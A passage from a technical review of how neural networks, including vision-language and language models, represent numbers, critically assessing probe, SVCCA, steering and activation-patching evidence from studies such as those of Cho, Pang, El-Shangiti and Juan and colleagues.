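Across the eight versions, the average overlap between numbers has a correlation of −0.996 with accuracy at choosing the larger number, based on Cho and colleagues' published averages. Training duration can't explain this correlation, because training on shuffled labels made the representations less sharp and the network less accurate. Overlap rose from 0.547 in the untrained network to 0.889, and accuracy fell from 93.2% to 68.9%.

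However, the near-perfect correlation depends on three networks that performed poorly. The networks trained on shuffled labels and on noise both had an overlap near 0.9 and an accuracy below 70%, and the one trained on simple striped patterns was also well behind the rest. The other five all scored between 95.7% and 96.7%. Among them the correlation is −0.42, which could easily be chance in such a small group.

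The correlation may also reflect general learning. When Cho and colleagues shuffled only some of the labels, the networks with fewer shuffled labels had less overlap between their representations of different combinations of number and proportion, but they also got better at recognizing objects, a skill unrelated to number. The evidence therefore supports the view that successful visual training sharpens number representations, but it doesn't show a specific link between that sharpness and the ability to compare numbers.

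Like the edits, these results describe the end of training. Cho and colleagues tracked the angle and overlap at a series of checkpoints in AlexNet and ResNet-50, another image-classification network. But their accuracy figures compare untrained networks with fully trained ones, so they can't show whether performance and geometry improved at the same time.

### When accuracy rises suddenly

When a network's performance jumps suddenly during training, researchers have a better chance of telling whether its number representation became sharp before or after the jump. If the representation was already sharp, the network must have needed something else as well before it could answer correctly.

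*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) describes such a jump. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited up to ten objects one after another. A network received the camera images and the arm's joint positions, and learned to predict the final count and the next movement. With a tenth of the training data, the network's accuracy stayed near chance for the first 20 to 50 epochs and then climbed steeply. The version pretrained on photographs reached 96.8%.

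Shangguan and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the distance separating two numbers' average hidden states and the difference between the numbers at epoch 250, after the jump. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.76 in networks whose accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 100%, so the order of the numbers along the line changed little as performance varied.

The relationship between accuracy and the order of the number line depends on the layer. The part of the network that tracks the count has two layers, and the published results cover four versions of the network, each trained on three amounts of data. Across these 12 cases, accuracy correlates with the order of the number line at 0.92 in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Eight of the 12 networks were at least 99.8% accurate, and the strong correlation in the first layer relies mainly on the two networks near 90%. The measure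 of order also leaves out scatter, so it doesn't measure sharpness.

A more powerful test would be possible because these networks mastered 1 first, then 2, then 3 and so on, with almost no correct answers for a number before its turn. One training run therefore contains up to ten separate jumps in accuracy. Researchers could measure *d′* between 6 and its neighbors at each checkpoint to see whether it rises just before the network starts to answer 6 correctly, then repeat this for 7 and 8. If each rise came just before the matching correct answers, a general improvement in the network would be a poor explanation. The training data contained more examples of small numbers, so the test would work best with equally many examples of each number.

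Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, probed an 86-million-parameter language model at a series of checkpoints. They trained the model to solve arithmetic problems in Indonesian by writing out each step from left to right before giving the answer. They describe three phases of learning, with accuracy rising from under 10% to about 60% in the second.

At several checkpoints, they trained probes at layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 to predict the correct next digit from the hidden state just before the model wrote the result of one of its steps. The probes became more accurate during the middle phase, between training steps 3,000 and 12,500, mostly in the last layers. The correct digit's lead over the alternatives in the logit lens also grew.

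The timing is consistent with a link between internal digits and answers, but it is limited evidence because the probe uses the state at layer 12, the last layer. The language head uses that same state to choose the digit that the probe predicts, so if the model writes more correct digits, the state will almost have to contain them more clearly. An early rise in layer 3 or 6 would be more informative, because much of the model's processing comes after those layers. A single-digit probe also doesn't measure how well the model separates nearby quantities.

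Another part of the same experiment gives better evidence about the order of learning. Lumbantobing and Situngkir prevented the model from using particular earlier steps in its working and measured how much worse its predictions became. Before the middle phase, blocking a step that the calculation required already worsened predictions more than blocking an irrelevant one. The model had therefore learned which steps depend on which while it still got many of the small calculations wrong, and it learned to produce the correct digits later.

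The scoring method may also explain part of the jump in accuracy. An answer counts as correct only if the whole number is right, so an error in any step can make it wrong. Suppose a problem needs five small calculations, each correct with the same probability and independent of the others. If that probability rises gradually from 60% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.6⁵, or 8%, to 0.9⁵, or 59%. A modest improvement in each step would look like a sudden new ability. Researchers should compare sharpness with the accuracy of single steps as well as of final answers, because final-answer accuracy can rise sharply even when nothing sudden happens inside the model.

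### Checkpoints of large language models

None of these five studies tracks the sharpness of number representations across closely spaced checkpoints of a large language model. Such a study could use the open Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout training.

A researcher could run the numeral comparisons of Yuchi and colleagues at each checkpoint, measure *d′* between numbers of the same length, and use a spelling or grammar test as the control skill. If early checkpoints always pick the second numeral, as Llama-2 and Mistral nearly did, accuracy could stay flat while sharpness rises merely because the model hasn't yet learned the task's format. Presenting each pair in both orders and comparing the model's scores for the two numerals would reduce this problem.

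A published series of checkpoints often comes from a single training run, so it can be used to compare changes and lags but not different seeds at the same point in training. Training several small models from scratch would allow that comparison, and Lumbantobing and Situngkir's model reached over 80% accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems with only 86 million parameters. If sharpness and accuracy still moved together after all these checks, the reason could be that both depend on a shared code or that a common cause affects each separately.

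## Testing whether probe and answer share a code

Let *z* be the position of a hidden state along the few directions that a count probe uses. The probe and the answer share a code if changing *z*, without changing the rest of the hidden state, changes the answer in a corresponding way.

The probe and the answer can share a code even when the answer is wrong. If the model's readout is faulty, a probe might read 14 from *z* while the model's later layers always convert the same *z* into 12.

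There are three rival explanations. First, the model may have two separate representations of the count, one that the probe reads and one that leads to the answer, and the same training may have improved both. Second, one feature of the input, such as how crowded the picture is, may affect the probe's reading and the answer by different routes. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes the general problem that two sets of representations can resemble each other because the same inputs cause both. Third, the probe may assemble the count from simpler information, such as the location of each object.

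| Explanation | Probe used on a new task or format | Readout directions of probe and answer | Errors on the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Keeps working, perhaps after rescaling | About as aligned as two probes with the same labels | Tend to go the same way |
| Two representations | Fails without retraining | No more aligned than chance | Unrelated among equally hard pictures with the same count |
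| One input feature | Works while the feature still follows number | Could be aligned or not | Related until the feature is held fixed |
| Count assembled by the probe | Works where the parts look the same | Probe's directions mark parts instead of totals | Probe's errors come from missed parts |

These explanations can each be partly true. For example, a model might have a shared code for rough magnitude and a separate route for the exact digits.

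### What successful transfer shows

A probe that works in a new setting without retraining is evidence that the two settings have something in common. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, detectors trained on plain three-digit additions predicted Gemma 2 2B's errors in word problems with about 85% accuracy, nearly as well as detectors trained on the word problems. But the two settings were very similar at the point where the detectors were applied, because the model wrote each step of a word problem as an equation and the detectors read the hidden state at the equals sign in both cases.

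Failed transfer shows less. Magnitude probes transferred poorly between decimals and scientific notation, for example, yet a probe trained on both worked well.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors* also tests whether the probe does the arithmetic itself. As early as layer 5 of 26, small neural networks could recover the two numbers being added, but probes for the first digit of the sum became accurate only in much later layers. If those probes had been adding the two numbers themselves, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too.

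The probes had only about 560 training problems, which may be too few to learn addition, so it is less likely that they did the whole calculation themselves. But a partial result in a later layer could make the rest of the calculation easy to learn. The researchers similarly conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum.

### Why aligned directions need a baseline

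The simplest way to compare two probes is to take the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two probes for the same property can have a low cosine, so a low cosine does not prove that the codes are separate.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared ten probes that all detected toxic text, each trained on a different sample of 500 examples. The average cosine between pairs of probes was only 0.25. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a puzzle-solving network, probes for the same target agreed at about 0.71 across random seeds in one analysis. In another analysis, several probes were 78% to 85% accurate but had unstable directions. A cosine of 0.25 between a probe for the true count and a probe for the model's answer would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing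 how well two probes for the true count agree.

A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the count moves the hidden state, because the probe can use some entries only to cancel noise. Suppose the first entry equals the count plus some noise, and the second equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The count moves the hidden state along (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with those weights.

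*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares successful and failed attempts at problems. There, the probe weights were much further from the direction in which the hidden states differed, with a typical cosine of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. Retraining the probes on overlapping sets of questions also changed the weights, and the least similar pair typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84. The corresponding figure for the differences between average hidden states was 0.99. Comparing those averages is therefore often more reliable than comparing probe weights.

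*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) instead weights the cosine by how much the hidden states vary:

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*w<sub>A</sub>*, *w<sub>B</sub>*) = *w<sub>A</sub>*<sup>T</sup>Σ*w<sub>B</sub>* / √((*w<sub>A</sub>*<sup>T</sup>Σ*w<sub>A</sub>*)(*w<sub>B</sub>*<sup>T</sup>Σ*w<sub>B</sub>*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' outputs on those data, so directions along which the hidden states barely vary have little effect. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between subjects, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For counts, researchers should calculate the correlation among items with the same true count. Otherwise, two probes will agree mainly because both outputs rise with the number of objects.

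The result also depends on the layer and token where the direction is measured. A direction in an early layer doesn't have to line up with the language head, because later layers can convert it. Garcia found that the direction for a count at layer 2 was almost perpendicular to the language head's rows for digits, with cosines no larger than 0.032, about what random directions would give. Garcia concludes that this misalignment causes the counting errors, but fine-tuning the attention layers greatly improved the model's answers while the alignment at layer 2 stayed near zero (0.009 before and 0.007 after).

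### The true count and the answer in four vision-language models

El-Shangiti and colleagues compared probes for the true count with probes for the model's answer in two InternVL2 models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, and two Qwen3-VL models, with about 2 and 8 billion. They made four sets of 1,170 pictures, each picture showing one to nine objects on a white background. The sets differed in whether the objects in a picture shared a color or a shape. The researchers also used CountBench, a set of real-world images.

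They trained three probes on the hidden state at the last token. One predicted the true count, one predicted the model's answer, and one predicted whether that answer was wrong. They tried several designs for the first two, including one with a single numerical output, one with separate weights for each count, one that placed the counts around a circle, and a small neural network.

On the four artificial sets, every probe design except the single-output one generally had an F1 score above 80% for both the true count and the answer. (F1 combines the share of cases a probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) The main exception was the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, where probes for the answer reached only about 60% to 65%.

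Probe accuracy for the true count leveled off in earlier layers, while accuracy for the model's answer peaked near the final layer. If the model converted each count to an answer by a fixed rule, such as turning every 7 into a 6, a flexible probe should have been able to predict the answer as soon as it could predict the count. The later peak suggests that something else also influences the answer.

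All the objects were the same size, so pictures with more objects also had more colored area. Both probes could have relied partly on area, which would fit the explanation that they use the same input feature. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect a similar problem in a separate test, where error probes did well on the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. They think those probes detected crowded pictures, on which the models make more errors.

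The same objection could apply to error probes in the language layers. For InternVL2-1B, these probes scored above 90% even though probes could not predict the model's answers well. The model was wrong on about 74% of the artificial pictures, so always predicting an error would give an F1 of 0.85 if errors are the class being scored. A probe that could also recognize the easiest counts would score even higher.

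#### How SVCCA compares the probes

To see whether the two kinds of probe relied on the same directions, El-Shangiti and colleagues used singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA. Researchers usually apply it to the activations of two layers or networks. Here both probes read the same model's activations, so the researchers applied it to the probes' weights:

1. Put the first probe's weights in a matrix *W*₁, with one row for each count and one column for each entry of the hidden state.
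2. Use a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that summarize the rows, ordered by how much of the weights they account for. Keep the first *k* as the columns of a matrix *U*₁.
3. Do the same for the second probe to get *U*₂.
4. Calculate *U*₁<sup>T</sup>*U*₂ and find its singular values, *ρ*₁ to *ρ<sub>k</sub>*. Each is the cosine of the angle between a pair of directions, one from each probe, with the pairs chosen to match as closely as possible.
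5. Average these values: SVCCA = (*ρ*₁ + … + *ρ<sub>k</sub>*)/*k*.

For example, suppose one probe uses all the directions in the floor of a room and the other all the directions in a wall. They share the line where the floor meets the wall and are otherwise perpendicular. The two values are 1 and 0, so the SVCCA score is 0.5. Two unrelated sets of nine directions in a hidden state with 2,000 entries would score only about 0.06.

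SVCCA can detect that two probes use the same set of directions even if they combine them differently for each count, which a row-by-row comparison would miss. But it gives each of the *k* directions equal weight in the average, so a direction that barely affects the probe's output contributes as much as the main one.

The circular and neural-network probes had SVCCA scores near zero. Probes with separate weights for each count were somewhat more aligned, and single-output probes were the most aligned. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the true count and the answer occupy misaligned parts of the hidden state. The single-output probes are weak evidence either way, because they were the ones that could not reliably recover the count.

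#### The missing comparison between seeds

El-Shangiti and colleagues trained every probe with three random seeds, but they don't report the SVCCA score between two true-count probes with different seeds. That score would show the highest alignment to expect from this method. A score of 0.1 between the true-count and answer probes would be strong evidence that they use different directions if two probes with the same labels score 0.9, but not if those two also score 0.1.

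The neural-network probe is likely to score low between seeds, because its 512 units start with random weights and two such probes can give the same outputs with quite different weights. Even for a linear probe, many weight vectors fit the data almost equally well when it trains on 936 pictures and reads a hidden state with thousands of entries. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found a related problem when comparing whole networks with one measure based on canonical correlations. Changing only the random seed could affect that measure more than a large change in layer.

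The models' accuracy could provide another check. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92.3% of one picture set correctly, so the two probes had the same labels for about 92% of those pictures, and their directions should be close if the method works. For InternVL2-1B, the labels matched on only 30% of the same pictures. The main averages pool all four models, which hides this difference between them.

The two probes in a pair could also come from different layers, because the researchers chose the best layer for each. Alignment tended to be lower when the layers were further apart. It was also low for some pairs from nearby layers, so distance can't explain the whole result, though unstable probe weights still could.

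#### Steering toward the true count

El-Shangiti and colleagues then changed the hidden state of InternVL2-1B to see whether the probe's directions affected its answers. If *y* is the true count and *ŷ* the model's original answer, they calculated

*v* = (*w<sub>y</sub>* − *w<sub>ŷ</sub>*) / ‖*w<sub>y</sub>* − *w<sub>ŷ</sub>*‖

from the true-count probe's weights for those two numbers. They added α·RMS(*x*)·*v* to the hidden state *x*, where RMS(*x*) is the typical size of its entries and α sets the strength. On pictures with varied colors and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak near 46%. On two other sets it rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Random directions had little effect at low strengths and reduced accuracy at high ones.

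The result shows that steering along the probe's direction can change the model's answer. But the researchers supplied the correct count when they chose *v*, so the result doesn't show that the hidden state already contained it. If they had steered the model toward 3 on a picture of seven objects and it had answered 3 just as often, they would have controlled the answer without learning whether the state contained 7.

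Steering toward wrong counts would show whether this is the case. Steering toward the probe's reading, without using the true label, would better test how much correct information the state contains. A direction between two unrelated counts would also be a stricter control than a random direction, which barely overlaps with any particular direction in a large hidden state.

Two details make the gains harder to interpret. First, the formula gives no direction when the model is already right, because *w<sub>y</sub>* and *w<sub>ŷ</sub>* are then the same, and El-Shangiti and colleagues don't explain how they treated those pictures. If only the random control disturbed correct answers, that alone would make it look worse. But strong probe-based steering sometimes lowered accuracy, so it must have changed some correct answers too. Second, the vectors added to the hidden states were large. The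 researchers tested strengths from 5 to 65, and at α = 30 the added vector is as long as a hidden state with 900 entries, roughly the size in such a small model.

The steering result also means that the low SVCCA scores don't show that the true-count probe's directions are irrelevant to the answer. If moving the hidden state along those directions changes the answer, they are relevant to it, even if a probe for the answer uses different ones.

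#### Asking the model again

El-Shangiti and colleagues used the error probe in their self-correction method to choose which pictures to ask about again. The new prompt told the model that its previous answer was definitely wrong. The largest average gain was 15.6 percentage points, from 34.6% to 50.2%, for InternVL2-4B on pictures with varied colors and shapes. But asking again about every picture in that set raised accuracy slightly more, to 50.9%. The gain therefore came from asking again, and the probe mainly reduced the number of extra questions.

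Averaged over the four artificial picture sets, the accuracies were as follows, in percent.

| Model | First answer | Always asking again | Asking again when the probe predicts an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| InternVL2-4B | 39.3 | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.7 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Compared with always asking again, using the probe to decide when to ask again substantially improved accuracy only for the smallest model. The probe is useful because it avoids many unnecessary questions, but this isn't evidence about whether the probe and the answer share a code. The probe could predict errors by recognizing hard pictures, and the second answer comes from a new run of the model with a different prompt.

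### Go boards with more stones than in training

Pang and colleagues tested whether a model could apply numbers it had learned from text to pictures. They built a small vision-language model and first trained its language part to count a chosen letter, which appeared up to 99 times, in strings of 361 characters. They then trained the full model to count black stones on 19 × 19 Go boards, which have 361 points. In this stage they never showed it a board with more than 49 black stones, but they kept training it on letter counts up to 99. They included white stones so that the model could not get the count by estimating how full the board was.

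The model counted up to 49 stones and up to 99 letters perfectly. On boards with 50 to 99 black stones, its accuracy dropped to 0%, even though it had learned to write all those numbers when counting letters. Its wrong answers clustered around 49 and small numbers such as 5 and 6, or were empty.

Pang and colleagues get the hidden number by adding up their probe's detections outside the model, and it stayed almost exactly right up to 120 stones. They trained the probe on boards with at most 49 black stones, but it only detects whether one point holds a black stone, and that task is much the same whether the board holds 40 of them or 100. Its success on fuller boards therefore shows only that the model still represents each stone.

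Pang and colleagues also found accurate readings in every layer of the small model's language part. If they used the same method, these readings show that information about individual stones persisted through the layers. To look for a total, researchers would have to probe a single hidden state at the end of the prompt. *Counting Circuits* (2026) suggests where such a total might appear in a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Layers 15 to 22 were the critical stage at which information from pictures of black dots moved from the image tokens into the language stream.

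#### What masking the stones shows

In another experiment, Pang and colleagues masked the tokens that the probe had identified for one to five black stones, so the model could not use them. If the model had counted *N* stones and they masked *k*, its answer should have dropped to *N* − *k*. It did almost every time when they masked up to three stones, and slightly less often with four. For five, they report 77.2% in one place and 73.25% in another.

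The experiment confirms that the model's answer depends on the tokens where the probe finds black stones. But masking a token removes everything in it, so the experiment doesn't test the particular direction the probe reads. It also doesn't test a representation of the total, because a model that counts correctly should give a smaller answer when fewer stones are visible. And the researchers used only boards with up to 49 stones, where the model already counted perfectly, so the experiment doesn't cover the puzzling failures that begin at 50.

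#### Comparing numbers the model can't name

The model could still compare some quantities above 49, the largest number of black stones on the boards used to train it for this task. Pang and colleagues showed it a board and a string of letters and asked whether the number of black stones equaled the number of target letters. It was more than 70% accurate over much of the range from 50 to 99, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell toward the upper end of that range and was near chance from 100 to 120.

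Pang and colleagues' "fractured magnitude hypothesis" is that the model has learned separate number spaces for vision and text, with no connection between them for visual quantities it hasn't seen in training. This explains why the model can't name the number when shown 75 stones, but it fits poorly with the model's ability to match 75 stones to 75 letters, which requires putting the two quantities into some common form.

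That common form could be rough. The model could reach 70% accuracy by accepting every matching pair and rejecting only 40% of the others, perhaps those with the largest differences. If the strings again had 361 characters, it could also compare the proportion of black stones on the board with the proportion of target letters in the string. Either method would rely on a limited shared code that isn't enough to produce an exact number.

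The failure to name larger numbers may have a simpler explanation. The model writes each digit separately, and no picture in training led to a two-digit answer beginning with 5 or more, so it may have learned not to produce such answers after seeing a picture. Even the answers 5 and 6 might be partly right. A model shown 57 stones could write the correct first digit and then stop, because when an answer to a picture began with 5 in training, it was always just "5". Checking whether the 5s came mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones would test this. If they did, the fault would be in writing the answer, and the model could still have a single number space.

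Pang and colleagues also found that in 73.58% of cases, the attention heads needed to count stones did not overlap with those needed to count letters. (Attention heads move information between tokens.) They regard this as evidence of separate circuits, but the language part of the model has only two layers with two heads each. If each task needed one random head, the tasks would share no head 75% of the time. If each needed two random heads, they would share none only 17% of the time. The 73.58% figure is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline for sets of the same sizes.

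#### The check on a larger model

Pang and colleagues repeated part of the work with Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy on pictures fell sharply above 5 stones and was close to zero by 15, but on text it stayed above 50%. The hidden number was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered on pictures but often off by exactly one on text.

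This shows that a large model can register stones accurately and still miscount them, but it is weaker evidence for separate number spaces. The researchers did not repeat the comparison task with this model and relied on probes to argue that it retained the magnitude. The prompt also asked the model to write down counts for each row before its final answer, so errors could have arisen in those written steps. The cause may also differ from the one in the small model, because Qwen3-VL was probably trained on many pictures labeled with numbers up to 20.

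### The case for a shared code

The strongest evidence for a shared code comes from Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*. They gave Gemma4-12B-it addition and subtraction problems with results from 0 to 99, as text or as a picture of the printed expression. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they found 22 directions in the hidden state that controlled the answer. When they replaced the values along these directions with values from another problem, the model gave that problem's answer 69% to 86% of the time.

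The next test applied the directions learned from text problems to pictures of the same operation, and those learned from pictures to text problems. The score is 0% if the transferred directions work no better than random ones and 100% if they work as well as directions learned for the new format.

| How the directions were transferred | Recovered effect |
|---|---|
| Reused without changes | 53.2% |
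| Rotated | 71.8% |
| Rotated and rescaled | 91.4% |
| Rescaled without rotation | 0.6% |

The directions for text and images therefore partly differ, but the numbers have almost the same arrangement in both. The move from 52 to 71 in one format is a rotated and rescaled version of the same move in the other. Within one format, directions from addition recovered 77.3% of the effect on average when applied to subtraction without adjustment.

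A probe that failed to transfer from text to images might therefore have succeeded after a rotation. Some common similarity measures, by contrast, ignore rotation. Juan and colleagues point out that representational similarity analysis, for example, compares only the distances between items, so it gives the same score whether two representations use the same directions or rotated ones.

Whether a rotated copy counts as a shared code depends on the question. A rotated copy shows that text and images have a common arrangement of numbers. But if the probe read one rotated copy and the answer depended on another in the same hidden state, changing one would not change the other, so they would be separate representations under the definition used here.

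The similarity might also arise only because the model is about to write the same digit in both cases. To rule this out, Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into nine that the output layer uses to distinguish digits and 13 that have no direct effect on the next digit. The 13 directions still had a similar arrangement across formats and operations. After alignment, the researchers identified a number left out of the fitting from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random sets of 13 directions and 5% for guessing.

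The model also used this information. Juan and colleagues took two numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the values along the 13 directions. The model still wrote 5 first, but its preferred second digit changed to match the other number's in 77.6% of cases. They found the same general pattern in another model, Ministral-3-14B.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) weakens the argument from separate attention heads. The study examined five tasks, including counting, in three vision-language models and identified the components in each model that were necessary for the text and image versions. Only about 18% of the components were common to both versions, yet those that processed the question or produced the answer could be swapped between versions with little effect. Different components can therefore do the same job, and may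 read or write the same code. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly finds that networks in general often perform alike despite having quite different representations.

### The case for separate codes

In experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, the components that processed the list or picture itself were much less interchangeable, and swapping them between the text and image versions greatly reduced performance. Image representations became similar to text representations only in later layers, too late for much of the processing that followed. Copying the later image representations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text, on average. A vision-language model may therefore start with separate codes and bring them together too late to use the count fully.

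Direct transfer in the experiments of Juan and colleagues is also compatible with separate codes, since the unadjusted directions recovered only about half of the effect. Their images contained printed numerals, and reading "17 + 35" from a picture may produce the same arrangement of numbers as reading it from text, even if seeing 52 dots does not.

The best evidence that probe and answer use separate codes comes from cases where the two respond to different influences. In Khoshnoodi and Bargal's work on exercise videos, for example, the probe followed the true count while the answers favored common numbers, although both came from the same final hidden state. The weak relation between probe errors and answer errors in the list-counting experiment also suggests separate codes, but those probes made too few errors for much of a comparison.

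The probe and the answer could share a code and still produce much of this pattern if the readout were biased. For example, the language head might combine the accurate count that the probe reads with a strong preference for 10 or 12. Changing the count in the hidden state should then change the answer whenever the change is large enough to overcome the preference. If the codes were fully separate, the answer should stay the same however large the change.

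Juan and colleagues used only problems that the model answered correctly in both formats. Their results therefore show how the model uses its number representations on those problems, but not on the ones it gets wrong, where the disagreement between probe and answer arises.

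## Changing the representation and watching the answer

A probe may decode a number that the model doesn't use, so researchers also change the hidden state and see what happens to the answer.

### Why decodable information may go unused

Training rewards a network for doing its task, so information that neither helps nor hurts can stay in its hidden states. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help it. Probes still recovered tense from its states with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a similar network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

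Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting embeddings, accuracy fell to about 61% for both networks. In a separate task, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about the *c* and did the main task equally well. A language model's hidden state has thousands of entries, so it could easily hold a count that no later layer uses.

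Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and measured how well the model could still predict words. Before any removal, it predicted words correctly about 94% of the time. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
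|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. The result for grammatical role shows why the random control matters. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-entry hidden states destroys almost all the information in them, whichever directions are removed.

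A model may also use a property in one task but not in another. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. A model might similarly use a count when asked how many objects are in a picture, but not when describing the picture.

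### Three ways to edit a hidden state

The edits described here don't change the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning with a probe loss. Let *u* be a unit vector that a researcher suspects encodes number. The position of a hidden state *h* along *u* is *u·h*. For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), the position is 2.

| Edit | New hidden state | In the example | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
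| Add the direction with strength α | *h* + α*u* | (2.6, 1.8) for α = 1 | 3 |
| Remove the direction | *h* − (*u·h*)*u* | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Swap in the position of another state, *h<sub>d</sub>* | *h* + (*u·h<sub>d</sub>* − *u·h*)*u* | (3.8, 3.4) if *u·h<sub>d</sub>* = 5 | 5 |

The researcher first finds a direction *u* using one set of inputs. The model then processes a new input up to a chosen layer and token, where the researcher adds α*u* to the activation and lets the remaining layers run. If *u* drives the answer, a positive α should raise it, a negative α should lower it, and increasing the size of α should move it further.

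Removing a direction tests whether the model's answers depend on it. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a second probe can often recover the property from what is left. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always choosing the most common label. Position 0 along a number direction may correspond to a particular count, so setting every state to the average position is often a cleaner way to remove the differences between counts.

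In a swap, the researcher runs the model on a donor picture with 14 dots and saves the hidden state, then runs it on a picture with 12 dots and replaces the state at the same layer and token with the saved one. If the model now answers 14, the donor's state has transferred the number. Replacing the whole state also transfers everything else in it, such as dot size, so swapping only the position along *u* is a more specific test.

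*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions of a swap test different things. Copying a state from a run on a clean input into a run on a corrupted input shows whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a state from the corrupted run into the clean run shows whether the original state was necessary for that answer.

### Controls for each edit

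Almost any large enough change to a hidden state will disturb the answer. The table lists ways to check that an effect is specific to number.

| Control | Adding | Removing | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other directions | Add random directions and directions for other properties | Remove equally many random directions | Swap positions along equally many random directions |
| Matched size | Give every added vector the same length | Choose directions along which the states vary about as much | Move the state equally far |
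| Several doses | Vary α on both sides of zero | Remove only part of the signal, then more | Move part of the way to the donor, then all the way |
| Unrelated abilities | Ask about the color of the dots | Ask about the color of the dots | Use a donor with the same count, which should leave the answer unchanged |

A steering vector can have a larger effect than a random direction without being specific to its target task, so random directions alone are a weak control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors of equal length that are meant to switch a model to another task. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.544 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.665 for a vector for a different task. In a Llama model, the effect was 0.824 for the target vector and −0.028 for the vector for a different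 task, so it did depend on the target.

A good control for number is a direction for another quantity, such as total area. A random direction may be one along which the hidden states barely vary. Juan and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their random sets from the main directions of variation in the model's states.

*PatchBench* (2026) measures the damage that activation edits cause. It includes MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, which can detect broader side effects. An edit that raises a count but also ruins the model's general knowledge has probably damaged the hidden state.

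Comparisons that label the options A and B also need to be run with the labels reversed, because a steering vector can evidently depend on the letters as well as on what they stand for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average effect of steering vectors was 4.94 standard deviations above that of random vectors with the original answer labels, and zero when the labels were reversed.

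An edit can also change the probabilities of a model's answers without changing the answer it gives. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B to choose a number from 1 to 30. In one case, editing a few units changed its choice from 17 to 15, although both runs began by writing "1". With another prompt, the same kind of edit changed the probabilities but never the answer. Researchers should report changes in both the probabilities and the answer, and should keep the model's raw scores because probabilities exaggerate effects when two answers are nearly tied.

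### Clear geometry in later layers, stronger effects in early ones

Cacioli measured geometry, behavior and the effect of edits in the same two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both trained to follow instructions. The experiment covered three kinds of magnitude:

- 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000;
- 19 durations from a second to a year;
- 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

For each magnitude, Cacioli averaged the hidden states from five sentences, then measured the distances between the averages. A logarithmic scale matched these distances better than a linear one in all 96 combinations of model, kind of magnitude and layer, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.96. The layers were 16 to 31, the upper half of each model.

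The models' answers were much less uniform. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time and had a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances.

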